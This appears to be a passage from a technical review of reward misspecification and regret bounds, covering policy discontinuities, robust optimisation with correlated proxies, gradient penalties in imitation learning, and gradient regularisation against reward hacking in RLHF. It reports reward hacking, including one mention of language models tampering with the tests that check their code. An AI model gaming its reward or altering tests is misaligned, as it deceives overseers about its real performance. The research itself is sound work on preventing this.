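The bound cannot be tightened without further assumptions. Suppose every step offers a choice between true rewards of 0.51 and 0.49, and R̂ scores both at 0.50. A policy that always takes the worse option is optimal for R̂ but loses 0.02 of true reward per step, which adds up to exactly 2.

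This argument doesn't involve slopes, so the bound holds even if R̂ is extremely steep. The argument also explains why coverage matters so much for average error. If we replace the sup-norm error with ε/p, the largest error that the average permits, we get the safety condition of Fluri and colleagues with 2 in place of √2.

Training rarely finds the exact optimum. If the policy's learned return is within η of the maximum, the middle bracket is at most η and the regret is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) + η.

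The main obstacle is that developers do not know ε. They can compare R̂ only with human judgements, which also contain errors, and extending the comparison beyond the training points is subject to the limits of the covering bound.

### Harm that costs less than the bound

Even a known bound on regret does not determine which policy training will choose. For example, a household robot can act carefully and earn a true reward of 0.9 at every step, or it can begin by breaking a vase in its way, which earns 0 for that step and 0.9 for every step afterwards. The careful policy has a return of 90 and the careless one 89.1.

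Suppose R̂ is 0.01 too low while the vase is intact and 0.01 too high once it is broken. Under R̂, the careful policy has a return of 89 and the careless one about 90.1, so the best policy for R̂ breaks the vase. Its regret is 0.9, which is within the bound of 2.

With these numbers, the bound cannot rule out a harm that loses the full reward of one step, or even of two, since losing both reduces the discounted return by at most 1 + 0.99 = 1.99. That may not matter if the two steps are merely wasted, but an agent can delete a database in a single step.

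A designer can raise the penalty for breaking the vase. If the penalty is 100 instead of 0.9, and R̂ is still within 0.01 of R everywhere, no optimal policy for R̂ breaks the vase at the start of a run. But R̂ has to fall by about 100 between a state where the robot just misses the vase and one where it hits it. With a Lipschitz constant of 5, a drop of 100 requires a distance of at least 20. A strict limit on the slope can therefore prevent R̂ from reaching the accuracy that the guarantee requires.

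### When a tiny change flips the policy

A small change in the reward changes a policy's return only slightly, but it can change which policy is optimal. Suppose a cautious action has a reward of 0.5000 and a fast action 0.4999. The optimal policy always chooses the cautious action. If R̂ overrates only the fast action, by 0.0002, the policy that is optimal under R̂ always chooses the fast action. The behaviour has changed completely, although the regret is only 0.0001 per choice.

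*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) gives conditions for such jumps. If every state has exactly one best action under R and under all rewards close to R, then a small enough change in the reward changes the action in any given state as little as we like. If a finite number of actions tie for best in some state, then any rule that picks one of them is discontinuous at R. Choosing at random among the tied actions does not remove the discontinuity. If ten actions tie, each has a probability of 10 percent, but an arbitrarily small bonus for one of them raises its probability to 100 percent.

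The proof starts from each action's long-run value, which is the return from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards. Xu adds a small bonus to the value of one tied action, then calculates which reward function would produce the new values. That function differs from R by at most (1 + γ) times the bonus, and any bonus above zero flips the policy.

Xu shows that if the reward changes by at most ε, each long-run value changes by at most ε/(1 − γ). An action that leads all others by more than 2ε/(1 − γ) therefore stays the best. The same margin argument gives a classifier its certified radius. For ε = 0.01, the lead has to exceed 0.02 if the task ends after one action, and 2 if γ = 0.99.

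These jumps come from selecting the maximum, so a smoother reward function does not remove them. In a language model, the sets of texts and next tokens are finite, so every reward function on them is already continuous in the formal sense.

### Does this explain how language models misbehave?

Xu uses the theory to explain a range of published failures, including models that tamper with the tests meant to check their code. Many of these cases involve an incomplete reward. If the reward counts only correct answers, a lucky guess followed by an invented explanation can earn the same reward as honest reasoning, so training does not favor honest reasoning.

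That explanation is plausible, but it does not require a discontinuity. If the true reward gives substantial weight to honest reasoning and the training reward gives it none, the two rewards differ greatly, so a large change in behaviour is unsurprising. The same is true when developers replace a weak test of a program with one that penalises cheating. Xu acknowledges that the size of the reward change is unknown in several of the cases.

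Another example is a reward that subtracts 0.0003 for every token by which a chain of reasoning misses its target length. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3, nearly a third of the reward for a correct answer. That is too large to count as a tiny perturbation, although Xu describes the penalty as a tie-breaker between equally correct answers.

Xu also trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a model that handles text and images, using separate reward models for safety, human values and general requests. Slightly modifying the safety reward model caused large shifts on several safety and values benchmarks, as did removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data. These results show that training was sensitive to small interventions. But Xu does not measure how much the reward changed, and he compares individual trained models, so ordinary variation between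 training runs could account for some of the difference. Xu also acknowledges that the theory lacks systematic empirical validation.

### Entropy makes the policy continuous, at a price

Adding a bonus for randomness removes the discontinuity. Entropy regularisation adds α times the entropy of the policy to the reward at each step, where entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. The best policy then takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's long-run value including the bonus. Xu proves that if two rewards differ by at most ε, the probabilities that their best policies give to any set of actions differ by at most

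ε / (2α(1 − γ))

With α = 0.1 and a single choice between the cautious and fast actions above, overrating the fast action by 0.0002 raises its probability by about 0.0005, rather than raising it from 0 to 1.

Over long runs, however, the guarantee needs a lot of randomness. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, limiting the change in probabilities to 0.1 requires α = 5. Choosing evenly between two actions then earns a bonus of about 3.5 per step, while the rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the policy would act almost at random.

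Another problem is that many harmful actions can be likely in total even if each one is unlikely. Suppose one action has a reward of 1 and a thousand harmful ones have 0.6, with α = 0.1 and a single choice. Each harmful action is only 1.8 percent as likely as the good one, but together they have a probability of about 95 percent. Xu recognises that this randomness reduces reward and suggests that it could contribute to fabricated content in language models.

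A KL penalty largely avoids this problem, because actions that are very unlikely under the reference policy stay unlikely unless their scores are unusually high. For a single choice, the penalty also makes the policy continuous, with λ in place of α in the formula. Xu trained with a KL coefficient of 0.001. If we treat each answer as a single action, a reward change of 0.001 could still shift half of the probability, so the policy can change almost as abruptly as a discontinuous one.

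### Value error and gradient error at a maximum

Derivatives matter more when actions are continuous, such as choosing a steering angle or a dose. Suppose an agent chooses a single action a, and the true reward curves downwards with curvature at least μ everywhere, meaning that its slope falls by at least μ for every unit of distance. The reward then has a single peak, a*, and is at least μd²/2 lower at a distance d from that peak.

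Let â be the maximiser of R̂, and suppose first that R̂ is within ε of R in value. The regret is at most 2ε, as before, so μd²/2 ≤ 2ε. This gives

d ≤ 2√(ε/μ)

Now suppose instead that the slopes of R̂ and R differ by at most δ. At the peak of R̂ its slope is zero, so the true slope there is at most δ. Since the true slope grows by at least μ per unit of distance from a*, we get

d ≤ δ/μ

With μ = 1, a value error of at most ε = 0.01 guarantees that â is within 0.2 of the best action, while a gradient error of at most δ = 0.01 guarantees that it is within 0.01. Both limits can be reached. If R(a) = −a²/2, adding 0.01a moves the peak from 0 to 0.01. For the same R, a learned reward that is 0.01 too low at 0 and 0.01 too high at 0.2 gives both points the same score, so its maximiser can be at 0.2.

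The difference in regret is even greater. With gradient accuracy, the regret is at most δ²/(2μ), which is 0.00005 here, compared with 0.02 for value accuracy. The next table shows how the comparison depends on curvature, again with ε = δ = 0.01.

| Curvature μ | Shift, value error | Shift, gradient error | Regret, value error | Regret, gradient error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00005 |
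| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 0.001 | 6.3 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Gradient accuracy gives the better guarantee as long as μ is above δ²/(4ε), or 0.0025 in this example.

It also helps an optimiser find the peak. The argument for δ/μ uses only the fact that the slope of R̂ is zero at â, so it applies to every local maximum of R̂. Value accuracy gives no such protection. Take

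R̂(a) = −a²/2 + 0.01 sin(10,000a)

The reward model R̂ is within 0.01 of the true reward −a²/2, but an optimiser that starts at a = 1 and follows the slope uphill in small steps gets stuck on a ripple almost immediately, at a regret of about 0.5. The regret bound of 0.02 applies only if the optimiser finds the highest point of R̂.

Without curvature, a small gradient error can move the best action any distance. If the true reward is R(a) = −0.005a on the interval from 0 to 1, the best action is 0. A learned reward of +0.005a has a slope error of only 0.01, but its best action is 1. The regret is still small, at 0.005, because a slope error of δ can cause regret of at most δ times the distance moved.

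A small error can still move the best action a long way if the reward is sharply curved only at its peaks. Suppose a robot can pass a post on the left, at a = −1, for a reward of 0.501, or on the right, at a = 1, for 0.500. Adding 0.001a to the reward reverses the order of the two peaks, so the best action jumps from left to right. Both peaks can be sharply curved, but the reward has to dip between them, which violates the condition that it bends downwards everywhere. *The Policy Cliff* describes the same kind of jump.

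In longer tasks, an action also affects the rewards of later states. Suppose the slopes of R̂ with respect to state and action are each off by at most δ, and a change in the action changes the next state by at most the same amount, with this effect halving at every later step. If later actions are fixed and γ = 0.99, the slope of the return with respect to the action is off by at most about 3δ. If the effect never fades, the bound rises to 100δ, and the advantage of accurate gradients may disappear. The guarantee is therefore much stronger for a stable machine, as it is in imitation learning.

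Few developers can train a reward model to match the true reward's gradients, because human ratings provide only values or comparisons. Penalties that just smooth the learned reward make its gradients smaller without making them correct.

### Preparing for the worst reward that fits the data

If developers cannot make R̂ accurate everywhere, they can train a policy to do well under every reward consistent with what they know about the true one. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) assumes that the true reward and the proxy, the reward available for training, have a known correlation r over the state-action pairs that a reference policy visits. Elsewhere, the two rewards may differ by any amount. Training then maximises the policy's worst-case return over all rewards that have this correlation with the proxy.

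The worst case has a simple formula. Put both rewards on a scale where they have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. The true reward is then r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a component unrelated to the proxy. An adversary would make this component lowest at the pairs that the new policy visits more often than the reference policy does. The resulting objective is

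r·z − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − z²)

where z is the new policy's average proxy reward and χ² measures how far its visits depart from those of the reference policy. Liu and colleagues prove that the true improvement over the reference policy is at least this large. If the value is positive, the new policy is better than the reference policy despite the flaws in the proxy.

For a policy that always gives one particular answer, χ² is 1/p − 1, where p is the reference policy's probability of giving that answer. Suppose r = 0.9 and the proxy scores the answer 5 standard deviations above average. If p is 1 percent, the guaranteed improvement is 4.5 − 3.75 = 0.75. If p is 0.1 percent, the formula gives 4.5 − 13.6 = −9.1, so improvement is no longer guaranteed. The formula therefore penalizes answers that the reference policy rarely gives, like the one full of cat emojis.

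Rearranging the formula shows that the guarantee is positive only if z is positive and z² exceeds (1 − r²)χ². For r = 0.9, z² has to exceed 19 percent of χ². For r = 0.3, it has to exceed 91 percent, which leaves little room for any departure from the reference policy that does not directly raise the proxy reward. If the new policy visits pairs that the reference policy never visits, there is no guarantee, because the true reward there could be arbitrarily low.

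Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose monitoring and tomato watering. They also tested it on a language task, where a model with 70 million parameters supplied the proxy reward and a model with 8 billion supplied the true reward. In the pandemic task, the proxy left out a political cost that has a large weight in the true reward. The new method had better worst-case returns than ORPO, an earlier method that subtracts a multiple of √χ² from the proxy return, and remained competitive in true reward.

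The new method's advantage in the worst case is partly built in, because the method trains on the same quantity that the comparison measures. The worst-case returns also exclude runs in which a policy visited pairs that the reference policy never visits, and the guarantee fails in those runs. The researchers reported separately how often such visits occurred. In a more independent test, they sampled 1,000 possible reward functions at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic tasks. The new method had a higher average reward and a lower variance than ORPO over a wide range of correlations.

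The method requires an estimate of how much more often the new policy visits each pair than the reference policy does. This estimate comes from a second network trained to tell the two policies' visits apart. Liu and colleagues found that training this network more thoroughly also improved ORPO and sharply reduced visits to unfamiliar pairs. But their bound on the network's error shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. The correlation r is also unknown when nobody can observe the true reward. The researchers tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return, which was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose monitoring. The guarantee applies to the real task only if the actual correlation is at least as high as the chosen value.

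## Gradient penalties on rewards learned from demonstrations

Developers can also infer a reward from an expert's demonstrations, without anybody rating behaviour. Adversarial imitation does this with a discriminator, a network that estimates the probability D(s, a) that action a in state s came from the expert and not from the learner. The learner then trains by reinforcement learning on the reward

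r(s, a) = −log(1 − D(s, a))

which rises as its behaviour becomes harder to distinguish from the expert's. Meanwhile, the discriminator keeps training on the learner's newer behaviour. Unlike behaviour cloning, this method lets the learner try out its own actions, so it can discover how to recover from mistakes.

A discriminator that separates expert and learner perfectly can produce a useless reward. Suppose that in some state the expert applies action 0, the learner currently applies action 1, and the discriminator has the form

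D(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(k(a − 0.5)))

The discriminator's steepest slope is k/4. Ordinary training increases k because a larger k makes both classifications more confident. With k = 100, moving the learner's action from 1 to 0.9 raises the reward from about 2 × 10⁻²² to 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is far too small a change for training to use. With k = 4, the same move raises it from 0.13 to 0.18. The flatter discriminator classifies less confidently, but its reward changes enough to guide the learner.

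### A penalty on the lines between expert and learner

The usual remedy comes from Wasserstein generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates artificial data, such as images, and a second network scores how real they look. The theory behind them requires a scoring function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. In 2017, Gulrajani and colleagues proposed encouraging this by adding a term to the second network's loss:

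λ · average of (‖∇D(z)‖ − 1)², with z = αx + (1 − α)y

In adversarial imitation, x is a state-action pair from the expert, y is one from the learner, and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The penalty therefore evaluates the input gradient at random points on straight lines between expert and learner samples. It pushes the gradient's norm toward 1, and λ sets the penalty's weight. For example, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) tried weights of 1 and 10 in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*.

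This penalty applies to slopes below 1 as well as slopes above it. A discriminator with values between 0 and 1 has an average slope of at most 0.1 along a line of length 10, so to have a gradient of norm 1 everywhere on that line, it would need ripples or slopes in other directions. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, also tried a one-sided version that penalises only slopes above the target. It worked about equally well, which suggests that the upper limit is what matters.

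The lines between expert and learner samples cover only part of the input space. If the expert's samples lie between 0 and 1 and the learner's between 2 and 3, every line lies between 0 and 3, and the discriminator can be arbitrarily steep at 4. A learner that explores there receives an unconstrained reward until its new behaviour enters the discriminator's training data. With many inputs, such as Humanoid's 393 state and action variables, the lines also miss most of the space between the samples. Even on the lines, the penalty applies only at the points where training evaluates it, as with the penalties on robot policies.

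Even when the discriminator's slope is limited, the reward's slope can also be much larger. The slope of −log(1 − D) is the slope of D divided by 1 − D. If D has a slope of 1, the reward's slope is about 1 where D is close to 0, 2 where D is 0.5 and 100 where D is 0.99. Blondé and colleagues argue that this suits the learner, because D is close to 0 for its early attempts and should approach 0.5 as it improves. The alternative reward, log D, has a slope of 100 where D is 0.01, so it has the drawback of being steepest during the learner's early attempts.

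### Training with and without the penalty

Blondé and colleagues tested the penalty in off-policy imitation, where the learner reuses stored experience from its earlier policies to save time on the machine. A value network learns to predict the return of each action, partly from its own prediction for the next state, and the policy follows the gradient of this network. Blondé and colleagues suspect that the discriminator overfits and creates narrow peaks in the reward, which the value network copies and the policy climbs. Adding up the rewards of a complete run, instead of using the network's own predictions, would average out isolated peaks.

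They used six simulated tasks, from balancing a double pendulum to making a humanoid run. They kept every twentieth step of 10 expert demonstrations, each about 1,000 steps long, which gave the discriminator about 500 expert samples. They repeated each experiment with five base random seeds and ran 16 parallel workers for 12 or 48 hours.

Without the penalty, the learner collected almost no reward. Spectral normalisation of the discriminator helped slightly. Adding label smoothing, which replaces the expert's label of 1 with a random number between 0.7 and 1.2, helped much more, but the learner still fell far short of the expert. With the gradient penalty, the learner came close to the expert's return, and label smoothing added almost nothing. The penalty made a large difference on every task except the double pendulum, the easiest one.

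Two other ways of learning the reward also did worse. The first treats the learner's samples as unlabelled rather than as negative examples, since some may already be as good as the expert's. It did not produce expert-like behaviour on any task, and on Hopper it levelled off at a return of about 1,000, compared with 4,112 for the expert. The second, random expert distillation, fixes the reward before the policy starts training and favours behaviour that resembles the demonstrations. Its learners found actions that kept them upright until the time limit, then stopped improving because almost every step already earned the same reward.

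The penalty mattered much less in on-policy imitation, which trains only on fresh experience. On-policy learners reached top performance without it, and on Ant and HalfCheetah they did so sooner than with it. The penalty still helped on Hopper, Walker2d and especially Humanoid. Its smaller effect in on-policy training supports the explanation that peaks spread through the value network, although on-policy training differs in other ways too.

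Blondé and colleagues call the penalty necessary and sufficient for near-expert performance, but only in their computational setting. They discuss a later comparison of more than 500,000 trained agents, in which methods that limit slopes explicitly were always among the best, but dropout, weight decay and mixing training samples could often match them. Spectral normalisation was also among the top methods in that comparison, although it had failed in Blondé and colleagues' experiments. They reply that the other methods also make the discriminator smoother, only less directly. That is plausible, but it makes the interpolated penalty one effective choice among several.

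### From a smooth reward to a smooth value function

A smooth reward does not guarantee a smooth value function, because a small difference in the current action can grow over time. Suppose the dynamics and the policy are deterministic. Let δ be the Lipschitz constant of the reward, A that of the next state as a function of state and action, and B that of the policy. Take two state-action pairs a distance d apart. Their next states are at most Ad apart, and the policy's actions in those states are at most ABd apart. The new pairs are therefore at most md apart, where

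m = A√(1 + B²)

After t steps, the distance is at most mᵗd, so the rewards differ by at most δmᵗd. Discounting these differences by γᵗ and adding them up shows that the Lipschitz constant of the value function is at most

δ(1 + γm + (γm)² + …) = δ / (1 − γm)

provided γm is below 1.

Blondé and colleagues state a smaller bound, δ/√(1 − γ²C) with C = A² max(1, B²). In their proof, however, they assume that the squared length of a sum of gradients never exceeds the sum of their squared lengths, which is false when the gradients point the same way. Consider a machine whose state s never changes, with a constant policy and a reward of δs. For γ = 0.99, its value function has a slope of 100δ, but their formula gives a bound of only 7.1δ. The corrected bound is exactly 100δ, and it preserves their main conclusion that the discount factor and the sensitivity of the dynamics and the policy determine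 how much of the reward's smoothness carries over to the value function.

| Growth per step, m | Bound for γ = 0.9 | Bound for γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8δ | 2.0δ |
| 0.9 | 5.3δ | 9.2δ |
| 1 | 10δ | 100δ |
| 1.05 | 18δ | none |

The discount factor has little effect on the bound when differences shrink quickly, but a large effect when m is near 1. When m is above 1, the bound can grow exponentially with the length of the run, an effect that Blondé and colleagues call compounding variations. With m = 1.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 57,000δ for a run of 100 steps.

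A steep policy alone can remove the guarantee. If A = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, the bound is finite only while B is below about 0.51. But the formula ignores that the policy may counteract the dynamics. For the expert that halves its distance from the target, the next state is x + u, so A is √2, B is 0.5 and m is about 1.58. The formula gives no bound for γ = 0.99, but a direct calculation shows that the value function's Lipschitz constant is at most about 4.1δ. The value function stays smooth here because the controlled machine is stable, which A and B alone do not capture.

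The theorem also assumes that the reward's slope is limited everywhere, which the penalty does not enforce. The theorem applies to the exact value function, but the policy follows a network's approximation of it.

Training failed without the gradient penalty on the discriminator, even though all the experiments also smoothed the value network directly. They used target smoothing, which adds small random noise to the next action when computing the value network's training target. For small noise, this acts approximately like a gradient penalty on the value network, but only with respect to the action.

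### Smoothing a learned dynamics model

The bound also depends on A, which developers usually can't change on a real machine, but they can smooth a learned model of the machine. In *Dreaming Smoothly and Sample Efficiently with Gradient Penalized Latent Dynamics*, Sonigra and Kumar (2026) added a gradient penalty to DreamerV3, which learns such a model and trains its policy on simulated runs inside it. The reward in this work comes from the task, not from demonstrations.

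DreamerV3 describes the current state with 32 variables, each with 16 possible values. One part of the model calculates their probabilities from a summary of the run so far and the latest observation. Sonigra and Kumar penalise the squared Jacobian of this calculation, estimated with random combinations of the probabilities. A second part predicts the same probabilities without the observation. The penalty affects this part only indirectly, because training pulls its predictions towards the first part's output. Penalising both parts took more computation and brought no clear benefit.

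The penalty's weight starts at 0.5 and falls during training, reaching 0.25 after 3,000 updates. It is reduced because assuming smoothness should help most while data are scarce. Keeping the weight high throughout worked less well.

After a million steps, the penalty had raised the average score by 17.7 percent over plain DreamerV3 on 18 simulated control tasks, and by 34.6 percent on the six more complex locomotion tasks. Much of both gains comes from one task, hopper-hop, where the score rose from 82 to 197 and the standard deviation between runs of plain DreamerV3 was 79. Without hopper-hop, the average gains are about 10 percent over all 17 tasks and 13 percent over the five locomotion tasks. Only one of the 18 scores fell, by 4 percent.

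Gains were smaller when the system learned from camera images. Training also took 1.5 times as long, although Sonigra and Kumar consider a factor of 1.2 to 1.3 more typical. They warn that the method may work less well on tasks with dominant discontinuities, where a smoother model would smooth the value function in simulated runs by misrepresenting the machine.

### Smooth rewards that miss the goal

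A learned reward function can reproduce the expert's behavior on the original machine without describing the expert's goal. Ovinnikov and colleagues study inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover a reward function that developers can reuse under new conditions. They are concerned that experts share a goal but have different habits, and that a reward function learned from their pooled demonstrations may reward those habits.

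In one experiment, five groups of experts crossed a grid from left to right by different routes, with 50 demonstrations per group. Without effective regularisation, the learned reward overfitted to the squares on those routes. Ovinnikov and colleagues then limited the reward's Lipschitz constant by penalising spectral norms instead of using the interpolated penalty. The reward became simpler, but it no longer increased from left to right, so it failed to capture the experts' shared goal.

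Their own method keeps the data from each group of experts separate. It multiplies the learned reward by a factor w and penalises the squared derivative of each group's training loss with respect to w, at w = 1. The penalty is zero only if no group's data would fit better with the reward scaled slightly up or down. A reward for one group's favourite route is therefore penalised if the other groups' data would fit better with a smaller factor. This causal invariance penalty limits the gradient with respect to a parameter rather than the input. On the grid, the method recovered the reward's increase from left to right.

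The researchers also tested whether learned rewards still work when the robot changes. They learned rewards for five simulated robots, randomly altered the robots' body masses, and trained new policies from scratch on those rewards. The table gives the new policies' true return for rewards learned by AIRL, a form of adversarial imitation designed to recover reusable rewards. The Lipschitz method in this test was the interpolated gradient penalty.

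| Robot | No penalty | Gradient penalty | Causal invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker2d | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

On Walker2d and Hopper, the gradient penalty turned a useless reward into a good one. On Humanoid, it cut the return by 60 percent. Returns varied widely between the five training runs, but the penalty also greatly reduced the return on Humanoid when Ovinnikov and colleagues altered joint ranges or ground friction instead of masses. With two other learning algorithms and altered masses, the causal penalty beat the gradient penalty on all five robots. The researchers chose the penalty weights separately for each robot and tried more values for the causal penalty, their own method, which may explain part of its lead.

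A limit on the slope of a learned reward does not determine which behaviour the reward should encourage. If a reward r has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so does −r, and the same bound applies to both value functions. A reward of zero everywhere is smoother than either. The only evidence for choosing r comes from the demonstrations, which provide no direct evidence about situations the experts never met. The sup-norm bound on regret requires r to be close to the true reward at every state-action pair, and the gradient penalty does not measure that distance.

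Even successful adversarial training can produce a reward that doesn't distinguish between actions. Once the learner behaves exactly like the expert, the optimal discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state-action pair they visit, so each pair gets the same reward of −log 0.5, or about 0.69. This doesn't harm the policy that was just trained, but a new policy couldn't learn from the reward which of those actions to prefer.

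Good performance during the original training is weak evidence that a learned reward is correct. When the policy and discriminator trained together on the unaltered robots, the causal penalty had no significant effect. It helped only when new policies learned from the finished rewards on altered robots. Ovinnikov and colleagues could measure this benefit because their simulator supplies the true reward.

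## Gradient regularisation against reward hacking in language models

A language model trained against a flawed reward can keep raising its score while its answers get worse, which researchers call reward hacking or over-optimisation. In one experiment in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), human evaluators found that an ordinary training run had improved the model by step 79 but made it much worse by step 158, although the reward model's score rose throughout.

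The usual remedy for reward hacking is the KL penalty of RLHF, which subtracts λ times the policy's divergence from a reference policy from the reward. For one prompt, this divergence is the average of ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) over the policy's own answers a. If the policy gives an answer 100 times as often as the reference policy does, the log-ratio is ln 100, or about 4.6, so with λ = 0.05 the penalty lowers that answer's reward by 0.23 points. The reduction is the same whether the answer is excellent or a hack, so a strong penalty also limits what the policy can learn.

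Some developers therefore leave the penalty out when they can check the answers with a rule, as in maths problems. Others retrain the reward model on the policy's new answers. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that this reduces over-optimisation, but that the gains start to level off after three rounds.

### What smoothness means for text

A reward model turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, so its input gradient is defined. But a policy can only output whole tokens, and most points between two embeddings do not correspond to any text.

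Distance between embeddings is also a poor guide to meaning, so certified radii are of little use for text. "Take these tablets with alcohol" may deserve a reward of 0 and "Take these tablets without alcohol" a reward of 1. If the embeddings of "with" and "without" are 0.5 apart, a reward model can give both scores only if the limit on its slope is at least 2. That limit also allows the score to change by 1 when "start" replaces "begin", if those embeddings are also 0.5 apart.

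The alternative is to define smoothness over edits that should not change the score. *KItCAT* (2026) does this for next-token prediction by limiting the average change in the model's predictions over a set of discrete, label-preserving corruptions of the text. This avoids the problem with "without", but someone has to decide which edits preserve the label, and the limit covers only those edits.

*Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) instead added small random changes to prompt embeddings and found that the log-likelihood of the model's continuation changed little. The paper cautions that this may not hold for arbitrary or discontinuous rewards.

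### A penalty on the policy's parameter gradient

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, penalise a gradient that exists even for discrete text. Let φ be the policy's weights and J(φ) the average reward of its answers. Training maximises

J(φ) − γ‖∇J(φ)‖²

where the gradient is with respect to φ, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. This is a parameter gradient, unlike the input gradients that most methods in the earlier sections penalise. The idea is that a hack often sits on a narrow peak of the reward, where small changes to the answer would lose the high score. The penalty should steer training towards broader peaks, where the reward is more likely to be right.

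Differentiating the penalty exactly would require second derivatives of a large network, so Ackermann and colleagues estimate its effect from two ordinary gradients:

1. Compute the gradient g₁ of the training loss, which is −J, at the current weights.
2. Move the weights by εg₁, with ε = 0.001. This is a small step in the direction that makes the loss worse.
3. Compute the gradient g₂ at the new weights.
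4. Restore the original weights and update them with g₁ + γ(g₂ − g₁)/ε.

The difference g₂ − g₁ is large where the slope changes quickly. In the maths experiments γ is also 0.001, so the formula reduces to g₂, and training uses the gradient from the slightly worse position. To keep training stable, the method clips g₁ and g₂ to a length of 10 and the combined gradient to a length of 1. It also excludes the embedding and output layers from the step in weights.

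The second gradient should in theory use new answers from the moved policy, but the method reuses the old ones, which keeps the added computation small. In one maths experiment, generating the answers took 7.4 seconds per step, and the extra gradient raised the update time from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds. In a small test with one run per setting, reusing answers gave the best overall result, a win rate of 58.4 percent, but generating new ones did better at the smallest γ.

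### From flat peaks to accurate rewards

The theoretical argument has three steps. The first, which Ackermann and colleagues take from earlier work on supervised learning, is that the penalty tends to favour flat maxima. The exact gradient is zero at the top of every smooth peak, narrow or broad, so the penalty can only influence which peak training reaches.

The second step goes from flatness in the weights to flatness in the actions. Suppose that no change to the weights of size up to some limit lowers the average reward by more than l. Suppose also that the policy adds Gaussian noise Z to a mean action, and that the gradient of the reward model with respect to the action has a Lipschitz constant of M. The slope of the reward model at the mean action is then at most

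l/D + MD/2 + M × (average size of Z)

where D is the distance the mean action can move in any direction without losing more than l. If this bound is small, the policy rarely samples two similar actions with very different scores.

The proof has a gap. It shows that D is at most the size of the weight change times the largest factor by which the policy's Jacobian can stretch it, but the bound on the slope needs a lower limit on D. Suppose the mean action is 0.001w for a single weight w. Changing w by 1 moves the action by only 0.001, so flatness in w is almost no evidence about the reward at other actions. A reward with a slope of 100 in the action would have a slope of only 0.1 in w. Using the smallest stretch factor instead of the largest would repair the proof for small changes, but the guarantee would be weak whenever that factor is small.

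The third step connects steep pairs of answers to errors in the reward model. A reward model trained on human comparisons converts a difference d between two scores into a probability σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) that people prefer the first answer. If the true reward has a Lipschitz constant of L, two answers within a distance δ differ in true reward by at most Lδ. Call a pair steep if its answers are within δ of each other but the reward model's scores differ by more than some K above Lδ. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the reward model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

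2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² × (share of steep pairs)

For example, if Lδ = 0.5, people prefer the better of two similar answers at most 62 percent of the time. If K = 3, the reward model predicts a preference rate above 95 percent for every steep pair. When one pair in ten is steep, the excess loss is at least 0.022.

This proves that steep pairs imply errors, but a reward model without steep pairs can still be inaccurate. For example, a model that gives every answer the same score has no steep pairs and is useless. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a flat but incorrect maximum, which could even cause reward hacking, though they did not observe this in their experiments.

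The second step also doesn't apply to language models, because they choose discrete tokens without Gaussian noise. The third step requires a measure of distance between answers under which the true reward is smooth. The paper suggests a distance based on meaning, but concedes that in maths the true reward may be nonzero only for one exact answer.

Even where the argument holds, it does not bound the response to a new prompt. J is an average over the training prompts, so if increasing a weight raises the reward by 5 per unit on one prompt and lowers it by 5 per unit on another, the two cancel and the penalty is zero. The method also leaves the reward model unchanged, so if a later prompt leads the policy to a different kind of answer, the reward model is as steep there as before.

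### Evidence that gradient size and accuracy go together

Ackermann and colleagues first tested the idea indirectly with reference resets, an existing technique that replaces the reference policy in the KL penalty with the current policy every few hundred steps. The task was to summarise Reddit posts. They used a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judgement so that they could measure the true reward.

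In a run with Pythia 1B, the gradient jumped after each reset and then shrank. As it shrank, the reward model's loss on the policy's answers and the drop in reward caused by random changes to the weights also fell. All three could have fallen because training was converging, so the run doesn't show that a small gradient makes the reward model more accurate.

Resets raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.2 to 78.1 percent for Pythia 1B and from 54.1 to 70.2 percent for Qwen2.5 0.5B. The win rate for Qwen2.5 1.5B hardly changed, going from 82.5 to 82.0 percent.

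Weakening the KL penalty doesn't fully explain why resets help. Each round multiplies the best policy's probabilities by exp(R̂/λ), up to rescaling, where R̂ is the reward model's score and λ is the penalty weight. After k rounds, the best policy is therefore the same as it would be without resets and with a penalty weight of λ/k. But Ackermann and colleagues tried a range of weaker penalties and a weight that declined on this schedule, and neither matched the resets. The training path therefore matters, although these results don't show that the gradient is the reason.

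A more direct test used the new penalty on the same task. With a strong penalty, the reward model's loss on the policy's answers fell below its value at the start of training. The researchers did not see this with the KL penalty or with resets.

### Results against the KL penalty

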